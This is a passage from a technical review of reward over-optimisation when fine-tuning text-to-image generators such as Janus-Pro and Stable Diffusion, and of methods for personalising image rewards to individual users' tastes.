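ImageReward fell from 0.76 to 0.67, although GenEval had risen from 0.78 to 0.86. An aesthetic score fell from 5.68 to 5.55, and DeQA, which measures technical quality, fell from 3.53 to 3.49. PickScore hardly changed. Most of these losses are small, and Ma and colleagues give no margins of error. Still, three of the measures ended more than 1% below the untuned model, and PickScore alone would not have shown this.

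Ma and colleagues trace the damage partly to how GRPO assigns credit. Janus-Pro's pictures for the same prompt often have almost the same background, but GRPO gives every token in a picture the same credit. It therefore makes a patch of grass more likely when the picture has the right number of cows and less likely when the number is wrong. These conflicting updates can make the model worse at drawing things the base model already drew well. In one unstable run, the model's bicycles gradually lost their structure.

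STAGE gives less credit or blame to tokens that closely resemble those in the same position in images with the opposite result. For these tokens, it also strengthens the penalty for moving away from the base model.

A second change concerns entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is when it chooses each token. Many different pictures get the same GenEval reward, and Ma and colleagues found that entropy then fluctuated during training. STAGE therefore gives the highest-scoring pictures in each group a bonus of

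0.4 / (1 + (base model's entropy − current entropy)²).

The bonus is 0.4 when the two entropies are equal and 0.2 when they differ by 1.

The table shows the effect of both changes. T2I-CompBench and ImageReward test the model outside the GenEval prompts it trained on.

| Version | GenEval overall | GenEval counting | T2I-CompBench number | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.442 | 0.76 |
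| Ordinary GRPO | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.439 | 0.67 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.477 | 0.74 |
| Full STAGE | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.528 | 0.80 |

Ordinary GRPO and STAGE reached the same counting score on GenEval, but only STAGE improved the number score on T2I-CompBench. A test that resembled the training could not have shown this difference. Ordinary GRPO did improve other skills on T2I-CompBench, such as colour (from 0.636 to 0.714), so its training had some benefit outside GenEval.

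These results are direct evidence that a remedy can improve performance on new prompts, at least according to automatic scorers. But part of the benefit comes from preventing training from breaking down, which is a different problem from over-optimisation. On a smaller Janus-Pro with 1 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO lowered the GenEval score, which was its training reward, from 0.64 to 0.57, while STAGE raised it to 0.80. If ordinary GRPO had over-optimised, its score would have risen. Ma and colleagues used the same settings as for the larger model, and gentler ones might have helped ordinary GRPO too.

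### Why scorers can agree and still be wrong

A second scorer can reveal an error in the first only if it doesn't make the same error. Suppose scorer A gives a picture q + s + a and scorer B gives it q + s + b, where q is how much people like the picture, s is an error both scorers make, a is an error only A makes, and b is an error only B makes. If training for A raises q, s and a by 1 each, A's score rises by 3 and B's by 2, but q rises by only 1. Adding more scorers that share only s with A wouldn't reveal that error, because their scores would also rise by 2.

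The widely used scorers are likely to share some errors. PickScore and HPS v2 both started from the same version of CLIP, OpenCLIP-H, so if it overlooks some kind of distortion, they may too. Each now has to assess pictures from models tuned to raise its score, but neither was trained on human judgements of such pictures.

Disagreement between scorers is therefore more informative than agreement, though it still needs interpretation. Black and colleagues also tracked the LAION aesthetic score in their four-prompt experiment with ImageReward. For "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, which they interpret as over-optimisation. But a picture with four separate wolves may also be less elegant than one with two, and some people would accept that to get the right number of wolves.

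Fresh human judgements are stronger evidence because people can notice faults that no scorer was designed to find, such as unwanted writing above the turtles. Raters can also share a bias, especially if their instructions favour attractive pictures over faithful ones. Raters are most useful when they did not supply the training data and can report faults as well as preferences.

### Holding training back

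A KL penalty for moving away from the base model is a common remedy, but the measured results are mixed. Ma and colleagues tried removing the penalty only for groups in which every picture had the same reward. The rewards in such a group give GRPO no training signal, so only the penalty updates the model.

Without the entropy bonus, this change lowered the GenEval score from 0.86 to 0.81 but restored ImageReward from 0.67 to 0.76. With the bonus, GenEval stayed at 0.87 and ImageReward rose from 0.74 to 0.77. The scores outside GenEval therefore improved when the penalty was reduced. But Ma and colleagues report that training became less stable and show examples of worse pictures, so here too ImageReward may have failed to detect a fault.

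Early stopping is simpler. Black and colleagues inspected the pictures and kept the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate. They cite work suggesting that a KL penalty may do little more in practice than early stopping. But one stopping point may not suit every prompt. In their test with four prompts, the aesthetic score fell early only for wolves, so stopping in time for that prompt might prevent further improvement on the others. A developer who inspects only pictures from training prompts could also miss damage on other prompts.

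*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* compares both remedies with a third, which weakens the change after training. DRaFT stores what it learns in a low-rank adapter, so each adapted layer computes

output = base layer's output + α × adapter's output.

Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully tuned one. The researchers trained the model to score well on HPS v2 and used PickScore to check for over-optimisation. Reducing α balanced the two scores better than early stopping or a KL penalty did. Their penalty compared the tuned and base models only at the last denoising step, so a penalty covering every step might have worked better. PickScore is also closely related to HPS v2, so it is a weak test of the result.

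Reducing α weakens the adapter on every prompt, including new ones, whereas a KL penalty directly covers only the training prompts. In the invented example, if detail changes in proportion to α, setting α to one third would leave the cats at d = 2 and the bridges at d = 1.67. People would then like both more than the base model's pictures. Choosing that value requires some judgement other than the reward, which is always highest at α = 1.

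### Using more than one reward, or asking people again

Combining rewards limits how much an image generator can gain from an error that only one scorer makes. If a developer averages two scorers, an image that only one of them overrates gets half the extra score, but averaging doesn't reduce an error that both share.

The largest DRaFT run combined PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION aesthetic score with weights of 10, 2 and 0.05. The researchers chose these weights by looking at sample pictures, so the reward also reflected their taste. The tuned model almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while the base model did so less than half the time. But even with the combined reward, they still had to limit the effect of the tuning, and they reduced α to 0.75 for the samples they show.

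Ma and colleagues also trained Janus-Pro-7B using ordinary GRPO with a reward that combined HPS, an object detector and a model that answers questions about the picture. ImageReward on DrawBench rose from 0.76 to 0.93 and the aesthetic score from 5.68 to 5.83, whereas both had fallen with the GenEval reward. The GenEval score barely improved, from 0.78 to 0.79. STAGE's changes to the credit each token receives raised all three scores further, to 0.98, 5.89 and 0.81.

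The mixed reward seems to have preserved the look of the pictures but eliminated most of the GenEval gain. However, this run also used different prompts, a learning rate one fifth as high and a weaker KL penalty, and these changes may explain part of the difference.

New human judgements can correct the reward where it has become wrong. In the invented example, a few choices between pictures at d = 2 and d = 4 would show that more detail is no longer better. More choices between the base model's pictures would not help, because the line already fits those well.

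The SEIKO experiment used the LAION predictor in place of human judges. Updating the reward model as the generator changed worked better than training it once on the same number of pictures. But SEIKO also favoured pictures its reward model was uncertain about, so updating may not be the only reason for the better results.

HERO collects new human labels in every round, but its published tests don't compare this with keeping the first round's reward. For a model meant to handle many prompts, the new labels should cover pictures for held-out prompts, because a habit that looks harmless in pictures of 45 animals may be a fault in a passport photograph or a road sign.

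## Preferences with many parts, conditions or conflicting raters

New judgements can correct a reward only if the reward is able to express what people want. One number per picture can be too simple for this in at least three ways:

- A preference can involve many attributes. Someone may care about colour, composition, detail and mood, and a choice between two pictures doesn't reveal which of these decided it.
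- The value of an attribute can depend on context. The same person may like fog in a picture of a harbour but not in a picture of a house for sale.
- People can disagree. Two people trained HERO on the same prompt for mountains, and one wanted green scenery while the other wanted snow.

### Bright landscapes and dark portraits

Suppose a rater likes bright landscapes and dark portraits. Let b be 1 for a bright picture and 0 for a dark one, and let p be 1 for a portrait and 0 for a landscape. This reward fits the rater's taste:

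reward = b − 2 × b × p.

Brightening a landscape adds 1 to the reward, while brightening a portrait changes it by 1 − 2 = −1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the rater chooses the brighter of two landscapes 73% of the time and the brighter of two portraits 27% of the time.

If the rater judges only landscapes, p is always 0 and the second term disappears. The simpler rule "reward = b", or "brighter is better", then fits the judgements exactly as well as the true rule, and more judgements of landscapes cannot show which is right. Training usually keeps weights small, so it would leave the weight on the unused term at zero. The reward model would then predict that the rater chooses the brighter portrait 73% of the time.

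Adding portraits to the generator's training prompts without any new judgements could make its portraits worse, because the wrong reward would then apply to them directly instead of affecting them only through shared weights. If half of the base model's portraits are bright and β is 0.5, the optimal generator under the KL penalty makes 88% of them bright, even though the rater usually prefers dark ones. Measured with this reward, the retained gain on portraits would be 100%.

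A few judgements of portraits would correct the error, because the reward lacks only one weight. But the developer would first have to suspect that the preference depends on the subject, rather than the season, the medium or the number of people in the picture.

### Several rules can fit the same judgements

If a reward depends on ten yes/no attributes, such as whether a picture is bright, detailed or symmetrical, an additive reward has 10 weights, one for each attribute. Letting every pair of attributes interact, as brightness and subject did above, adds 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 weights, for a total of 55. Some preferences also require a term for three attributes at once, such as rewarding only the single blue rose in a vase that HERO's raters wanted.

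When a person chooses between two pictures, the choice gives evidence about one weighted sum of the differences between them. Twenty choices by one person therefore test at most 20 combinations of the 55 weights. The weights can still be changed in at least 35 independent ways without affecting the predicted probability of any of those choices, but such changes can alter the predictions for other pictures.

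Even the ten weights of an additive reward can be hard to learn if the attributes tend to occur together. In HERO's labels, for example, single blue roses might tend to appear with dark backgrounds.

Asking people for reasons can help. *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who likes cool colours and dislikes pixel art. When this person rates pixel art in cool colours, a "like" or "dislike" combines two opposite opinions. A short comment can state both, though some people find it hard to explain their taste.

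### How a 60% majority can become 98% of the pictures

Disagreement causes a different problem, which more data doesn't solve. Suppose 60% of people prefer bright pictures and 40% prefer dark ones. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this split into a reward gap of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the base model's odds of making a bright picture by exp(0.405 / β). With β = 0.1, this is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the base model makes bright and dark pictures equally often, about 98% (58 / 59) of the tuned model's pictures will be bright.

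The table shows the share of bright pictures for different majorities and penalties, always starting from equal odds.

| People who prefer bright | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 1.099 | 75% | 90% | more than 99.9% |

With β = 1, the pictures match the split in people's preferences. With a weaker penalty, they over-represent the majority's preference, even though the reward model has learned the split perfectly.

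This exaggeration makes sense if the generator has no information about the user. A random user gets the kind of picture they prefer about 60% of the time when 98% of the pictures are bright, but only 52% of the time when 60% are bright (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). However, the minority who prefer dark pictures almost never get one unless they ask for it. A generator given each user's taste could satisfy everyone.

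The same 60% could come from people who each choose bright pictures six times out of ten. In that case, knowing who the user is would not help. To distinguish these cases, a developer needs several judgements from each person and a record of who made them.

### Learning one person's weights

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, use such records to give each person their own reward while leaving the generator unchanged. They assume that people judge pictures on the same qualities but give them different weights:

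reward for user u = λ_u · s(prompt, picture).

Here s is a list of 50 scores that all users share, and λ_u is a list of 50 weights for one user. To build the scores, a vision-language model checked 50,000 Pick-a-Pic images for about 512 attributes, such as art style and mood. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, reduced these to 50 dimensions. Another network then learned from the attributes and human choices to score new images on these dimensions.

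For each pair a user has judged, let Δs be the preferred picture's scores minus the rejected picture's. The program chooses the weights that maximise

sum of log σ(λ_u · Δs) − γ × |λ_u|²,

where σ is the logistic function. The first part is the Bradley–Terry fit, and the second discourages large weights. In the full version, λ_u is the sum of a list shared by everyone and a personal deviation, and the penalty applies only to the deviation. A user with few judgements therefore stays close to the average taste.

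If a user has judged 15 pairs, at least 35 of their 50 weights, one for each dimension, remain undetermined. Allowing every pair of dimensions to interact would increase the number of weights from 50 to 1,275.

Bai and colleagues tested the method on 631 Pick-a-Pic users. They held out 50 pairs from each user and fitted the weights to the rest. The table shows how often the method predicted the held-out choices. "Trained further" means the scoring network also learned from these users' training pairs.

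| Scoring network | Same weights for everyone | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Trained further | 69.5% | 77.1% |

Personal weights added about 8 or 9 points in each row. They also helped people who had given little feedback. Bai and colleagues grouped users by their number of training pairs, starting with 11 to 20, and personal weights beat shared ones by 5.5 to 7.9 points in every group. Combining a shared list with personal deviations made no difference for the group with the fewest pairs, although it should help most when data is scarce. It added 1.1 points for the next group and 0.7 for users with 31 to 60 pairs.

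For someone who starts using the system after training, 74.7% is probably a better estimate than 77.1%, because the scoring network would not have been trained on that person's choices. Even 74.7% may be too high for casual users, because Bai and colleagues selected the people with the most judgements, and 390 of the 631 had more than 60 training pairs.

The held-out choices may also include prompts seen in training, because Pick-a-Pic users can judge several pairs for one prompt, and Bai and colleagues don't say that they kept all the pairs for a prompt on the same side of the split. Some of the 77.1% may therefore reflect what a user wanted from a particular prompt rather than a taste that applies to other prompts.

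The method can represent the taste for bright landscapes and dark portraits only if a shared dimension captures it. This is possible in principle because the scores can depend on the prompt. But each user's 50 weights stay the same for every prompt, and changing them can't add a condition that the dimensions lack.

### Why invented tastes are easier to predict

Accuracy was higher when Bai and colleagues simulated five users, each with tastes defined as a weighted sum of five scores: CLIP similarity, the LAION aesthetic score, colourfulness, HPS v2 and PickScore. They labelled 100 training pairs and 100 test pairs by this sum, and repeated the experiment three times. The fitted weights predicted between 88.7% and 91.0% of the test choices, compared with 77.0% to 81.7% for the best single score.

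This test favours the method because the invented tastes have exactly the form it assumes. The method is given the right five scores and has to find only their five weights. The users never contradict themselves, and none of them wants brightness in one kind of picture and darkness in another. The result shows that the fitting procedure works when its assumptions hold, but not how often real tastes meet those assumptions.

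Even under these conditions, the method predicted choices better than it recovered the reasons for them. The table gives one invented user's true weights and the average fitted weights.

| | CLIP | Aesthetic score | Colourfulness | HPS v2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Fitted weight | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The fit doubled the weight of PickScore and ignored the aesthetic score, but still predicted about 89% of this user's test choices. The scores overlap, so a change in one weight can make up for a change in another. The error could matter more in generation, where the program might produce pictures with a high PickScore that this user would not rate highly.

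In *PreferThinker*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between simulated and real people. Their model looks at pictures a user liked and disliked, then describes the user's taste by art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation. It uses this description to score two new pictures and choose one. Xu and colleagues trained it on simulated users, whose tastes they had built from the same five elements.

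The table shows the accuracy of ViPer's scorer on simulated users whose tastes were not in its training data, and on 894 samples from real Pick-a-Pic users. The scorer also uses pictures the person liked and disliked, while PickScore uses no information about the person.

| Judge | Simulated, one taste | Simulated, several tastes | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferThinker | 96.4% | 92.8% | 65.7% |
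| ViPer's scorer | 93.4% | 80.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 85.2% | 65.7% |
| PickScore | 51.2% | 56.4% | 67.9% |

PickScore was barely better than chance on the simulated users but did best on the real ones. Training on Pick-a-Pic gave it an advantage, and its 2.2-point lead over PreferThinker could be due to chance. Still, knowing what a person had liked before helped the other judges far less with real people than with simulated ones. Mo and colleagues' PrefDisc, which also learned from simulated users, had the same difficulty.

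Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to Pick-a-Pic's labels, which they say reflect general preferences even when grouped by user. This is only partly convincing, because the labels are individual people's choices, and Bai and colleagues predicted such choices much better with personal weights than with shared ones. The two studies' accuracies aren't directly comparable, because they used different users and different amounts of feedback. But the results suggest that Pick-a-Pic contains individual tastes, which a description based on five visual elements may miss.

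All three judges in the table that use a person's history also did worse when a simulated user had several tastes. PreferThinker lost 3.6 points and ViPer's scorer lost 13.4. Xu and colleagues don't describe linking each taste to particular subjects, so this doesn't test conditional preferences, such as wanting bright landscapes but dark portraits.

### How much does it help to know the person?

A newer dataset gives a lower estimate of the benefit for real people. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated pictures for *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. About 15 people rated each picture, so the dataset shows much more directly than Pick-a-Pic where people disagree about the same image.

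Their model, PAMELA, learns an embedding for each person in its training data. It also uses details such as age and experience with art. For a new person, it averages the embeddings of pictures that the person has rated, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. It then finds the training users with the most similar averages and combines what it learned about them:

new person's embedding = sum of (similarity weight × training user's embedding).

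For 27 people who were not in the training data, PAMELA ordered 66.3% of pairs in line with each person's own ratings. HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for everyone, did so for 64.3%. When the target was people's average rating instead, the two models were almost equal, at 68.0% and 67.7%.

So personalisation may be worth about 2 points here, much less than the 8 or 9 in Bai and colleagues' experiment. PAMELA's advantage could also partly come from training on the same kinds of picture as in the test. The results may differ partly because Pick-a-Pic users judged pictures for their own prompts, so their choices reflected their plans and favourite subjects as well as their visual taste, whereas Maerten and colleagues gave people pictures to rate. Bai and colleagues also had more feedback from most users and compared their method with their own general model rather than with HPSv3.

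The number of examples a model needs depends heavily on the kind of examples and whose taste it is learning. With simulated users, the accuracy of ViPer's scorer rose until it had seen about 18 liked and disliked pictures, then levelled off at about 91%. Eighteen pictures may not be enough for a real person, since the same scorer did much worse on real users in Xu and colleagues' test.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a reward model that infers which qualities matter to a user from a few of their past preferences and the pictures being compared. The criteria can therefore differ from one pair to the next, which could in principle accommodate preferences that depend on context. But a few examples could fit several explanations of what the user wants, so the model's explanation could be fluent and still be wrong.

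### Personal pictures from an unchanged generator

Bai and colleagues use a reward that predicts a user's choices to adjust the starting noise for each picture. Their program makes a picture with Stable Diffusion 3.5, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the user's reward, and makes the picture again. It repeats this for 30 optimisation steps, so each picture takes far more computing than usual. Because the generator's weights stay fixed, the user's reward has to be right for every new prompt, as in Yoon and colleagues' method for removing watermarks.

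GPT-5.5 picked the personalised picture over the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons, using a profile of each user's taste that it had written from ten of the user's past choices. General scorers showed no consistent improvement, with win rates between 45.4% and 52.0%, which suggests that the method did more than make pictures generally prettier. But no real users judged the results, and GPT-5.5 may misjudge individual tastes, as its predecessor GPT-4o often did in Xu and colleagues' test.

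ViPer provides evidence from the people themselves. Salehi and colleagues invited 20 people to comment on 8 to 20 varied pictures. A vision-language model turned each person's comments into a list of attributes they liked and another of attributes they disliked. ViPer adds these to the prompt's embedding:

new embedding = E(prompt) + β × (E(liked) − E(disliked)),

where E is the generator's text encoder and β, here, controls the strength of the personalisation. ViPer also adjusts the predicted noise at each denoising step in the same direction.

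Each person then ranked eight pictures for each of 12 to 15 prompts. When seven of the pictures came from the ordinary generator, participants ranked the one made for them first 86.1% of the time. When the other seven were made for other people, participants ranked their own first 65.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The second test is more informative because a general improvement in quality would help all eight pictures. It is direct human evidence that a taste expressed about some pictures can carry over to others, although the generator's weights did not have to learn that taste.

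However, ViPer doesn't capture conditional preferences well. The instructions for extracting attributes tell the model to ignore subject matter, so the lists can't record a preference like "dark, but only for portraits". Someone with that taste could have both "bright" and "dark" among their liked attributes, and ViPer would apply both to every prompt.

### Tuning a separate generator for each person

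Salehi and colleagues also compared ViPer with tuning the weights of a separate copy of Stable Diffusion for each simulated user. The reward was the CLIP similarity between a picture and the text listing that user's likes and dislikes.

The tuned models picked up the users' tastes but lost variety as training continued. In milder cases, the same faces, textures or extreme patterns kept appearing. In the worst cases, a model ignored the prompt completely and always produced the same high-scoring pictures. Some of a user's preferences also disappeared because satisfying others raised the score more easily.

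Like the LAION predictor, this reward ignores the prompt, which helps to explain these failures. A reward that also checked the prompt, or one of the usual ways of limiting training, might have prevented much of the damage, so the result doesn't show that tuning for one person always fails. But each user would still need a separate training run, and errors in a reward learned from one person's few judgements would end up in the model's weights.

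### One generator for many tastes

A developer can instead train one generator for many users and tell it whose taste to follow. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called PPD. A vision-language model turns a few pairs of images that a user has judged into an embedding of that user's taste. The generator receives this embedding along with the prompt, through additional attention layers. Dang and colleagues then train the generator on choices from many users, with a version of Diffusion-DPO.

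Because the reward now depends on the user as well as the prompt, the KL-penalised optimum differs for each user. In the earlier example, the same weights could produce bright pictures for people who like them and dark pictures for people who prefer those, if the embedding distinguishes the two groups.

The same idea applies to training on several rewards. The simplest way to combine them is to add them, as in the largest DRaFT run, but this imposes the same compromise on every user. It also lets a large gain in beauty make up for a missing object, even if the user would never accept that trade.

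Dang and colleagues used PPD to train one model on three rewards (CLIP similarity, aesthetic quality and HPS), with an input indicating which to favour. They report that the model improved all three and could move smoothly between them when generating images. This suggests that one set of weights can hold several preferences without averaging them, at least when each has its own reward model. It is less clear whether this works for preferences that conflict only in certain contexts.

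Dang and colleagues report that, for new users, PPD needed only four pairs of pictures the user had judged to beat its base model, Stable Cascade, in 76% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Part of this gain may come from general preference training, which would have improved the pictures even without the user's embedding. Comparing PPD with the same model given another user's embedding would isolate the effect of personalisation, much as ViPer's second test did.

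In Bai and colleagues' reproduction of PPD with Stable Diffusion 3.5, its win rate over the base model was only 58.5%. The generator and judge differed from those in the original study, so the lower figure doesn't refute the original result. However, adding a written description of the user's taste to the prompt achieved 55.7% on its own, so only a small part of the gain clearly required new weights.

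Other methods similarly share information between users. *PIPE* represents each person as a weighted mixture of basic user types and reports a 63.2% win rate over PPD. *Premier* (2026) also combines existing user embeddings to represent a new person. It outperformed the comparison methods on ViPer's automatic score for 20 users, but this is weak evidence if that score predicts people's choices as poorly as it did in Xu and colleagues' test. For image editing, *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes Collaborative DPO, which links people with similar tastes in a network and encourages the model to treat them alike.

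Borrowing judgements from similar users reduces the number each person must make, but it can also carry over preferences they don't share. If a system has seen two people choose only between landscapes, and both prefer bright ones, it has to guess whether they also agree about portraits. It would therefore be useful to ask a new user next about images on which otherwise similar people disagree.
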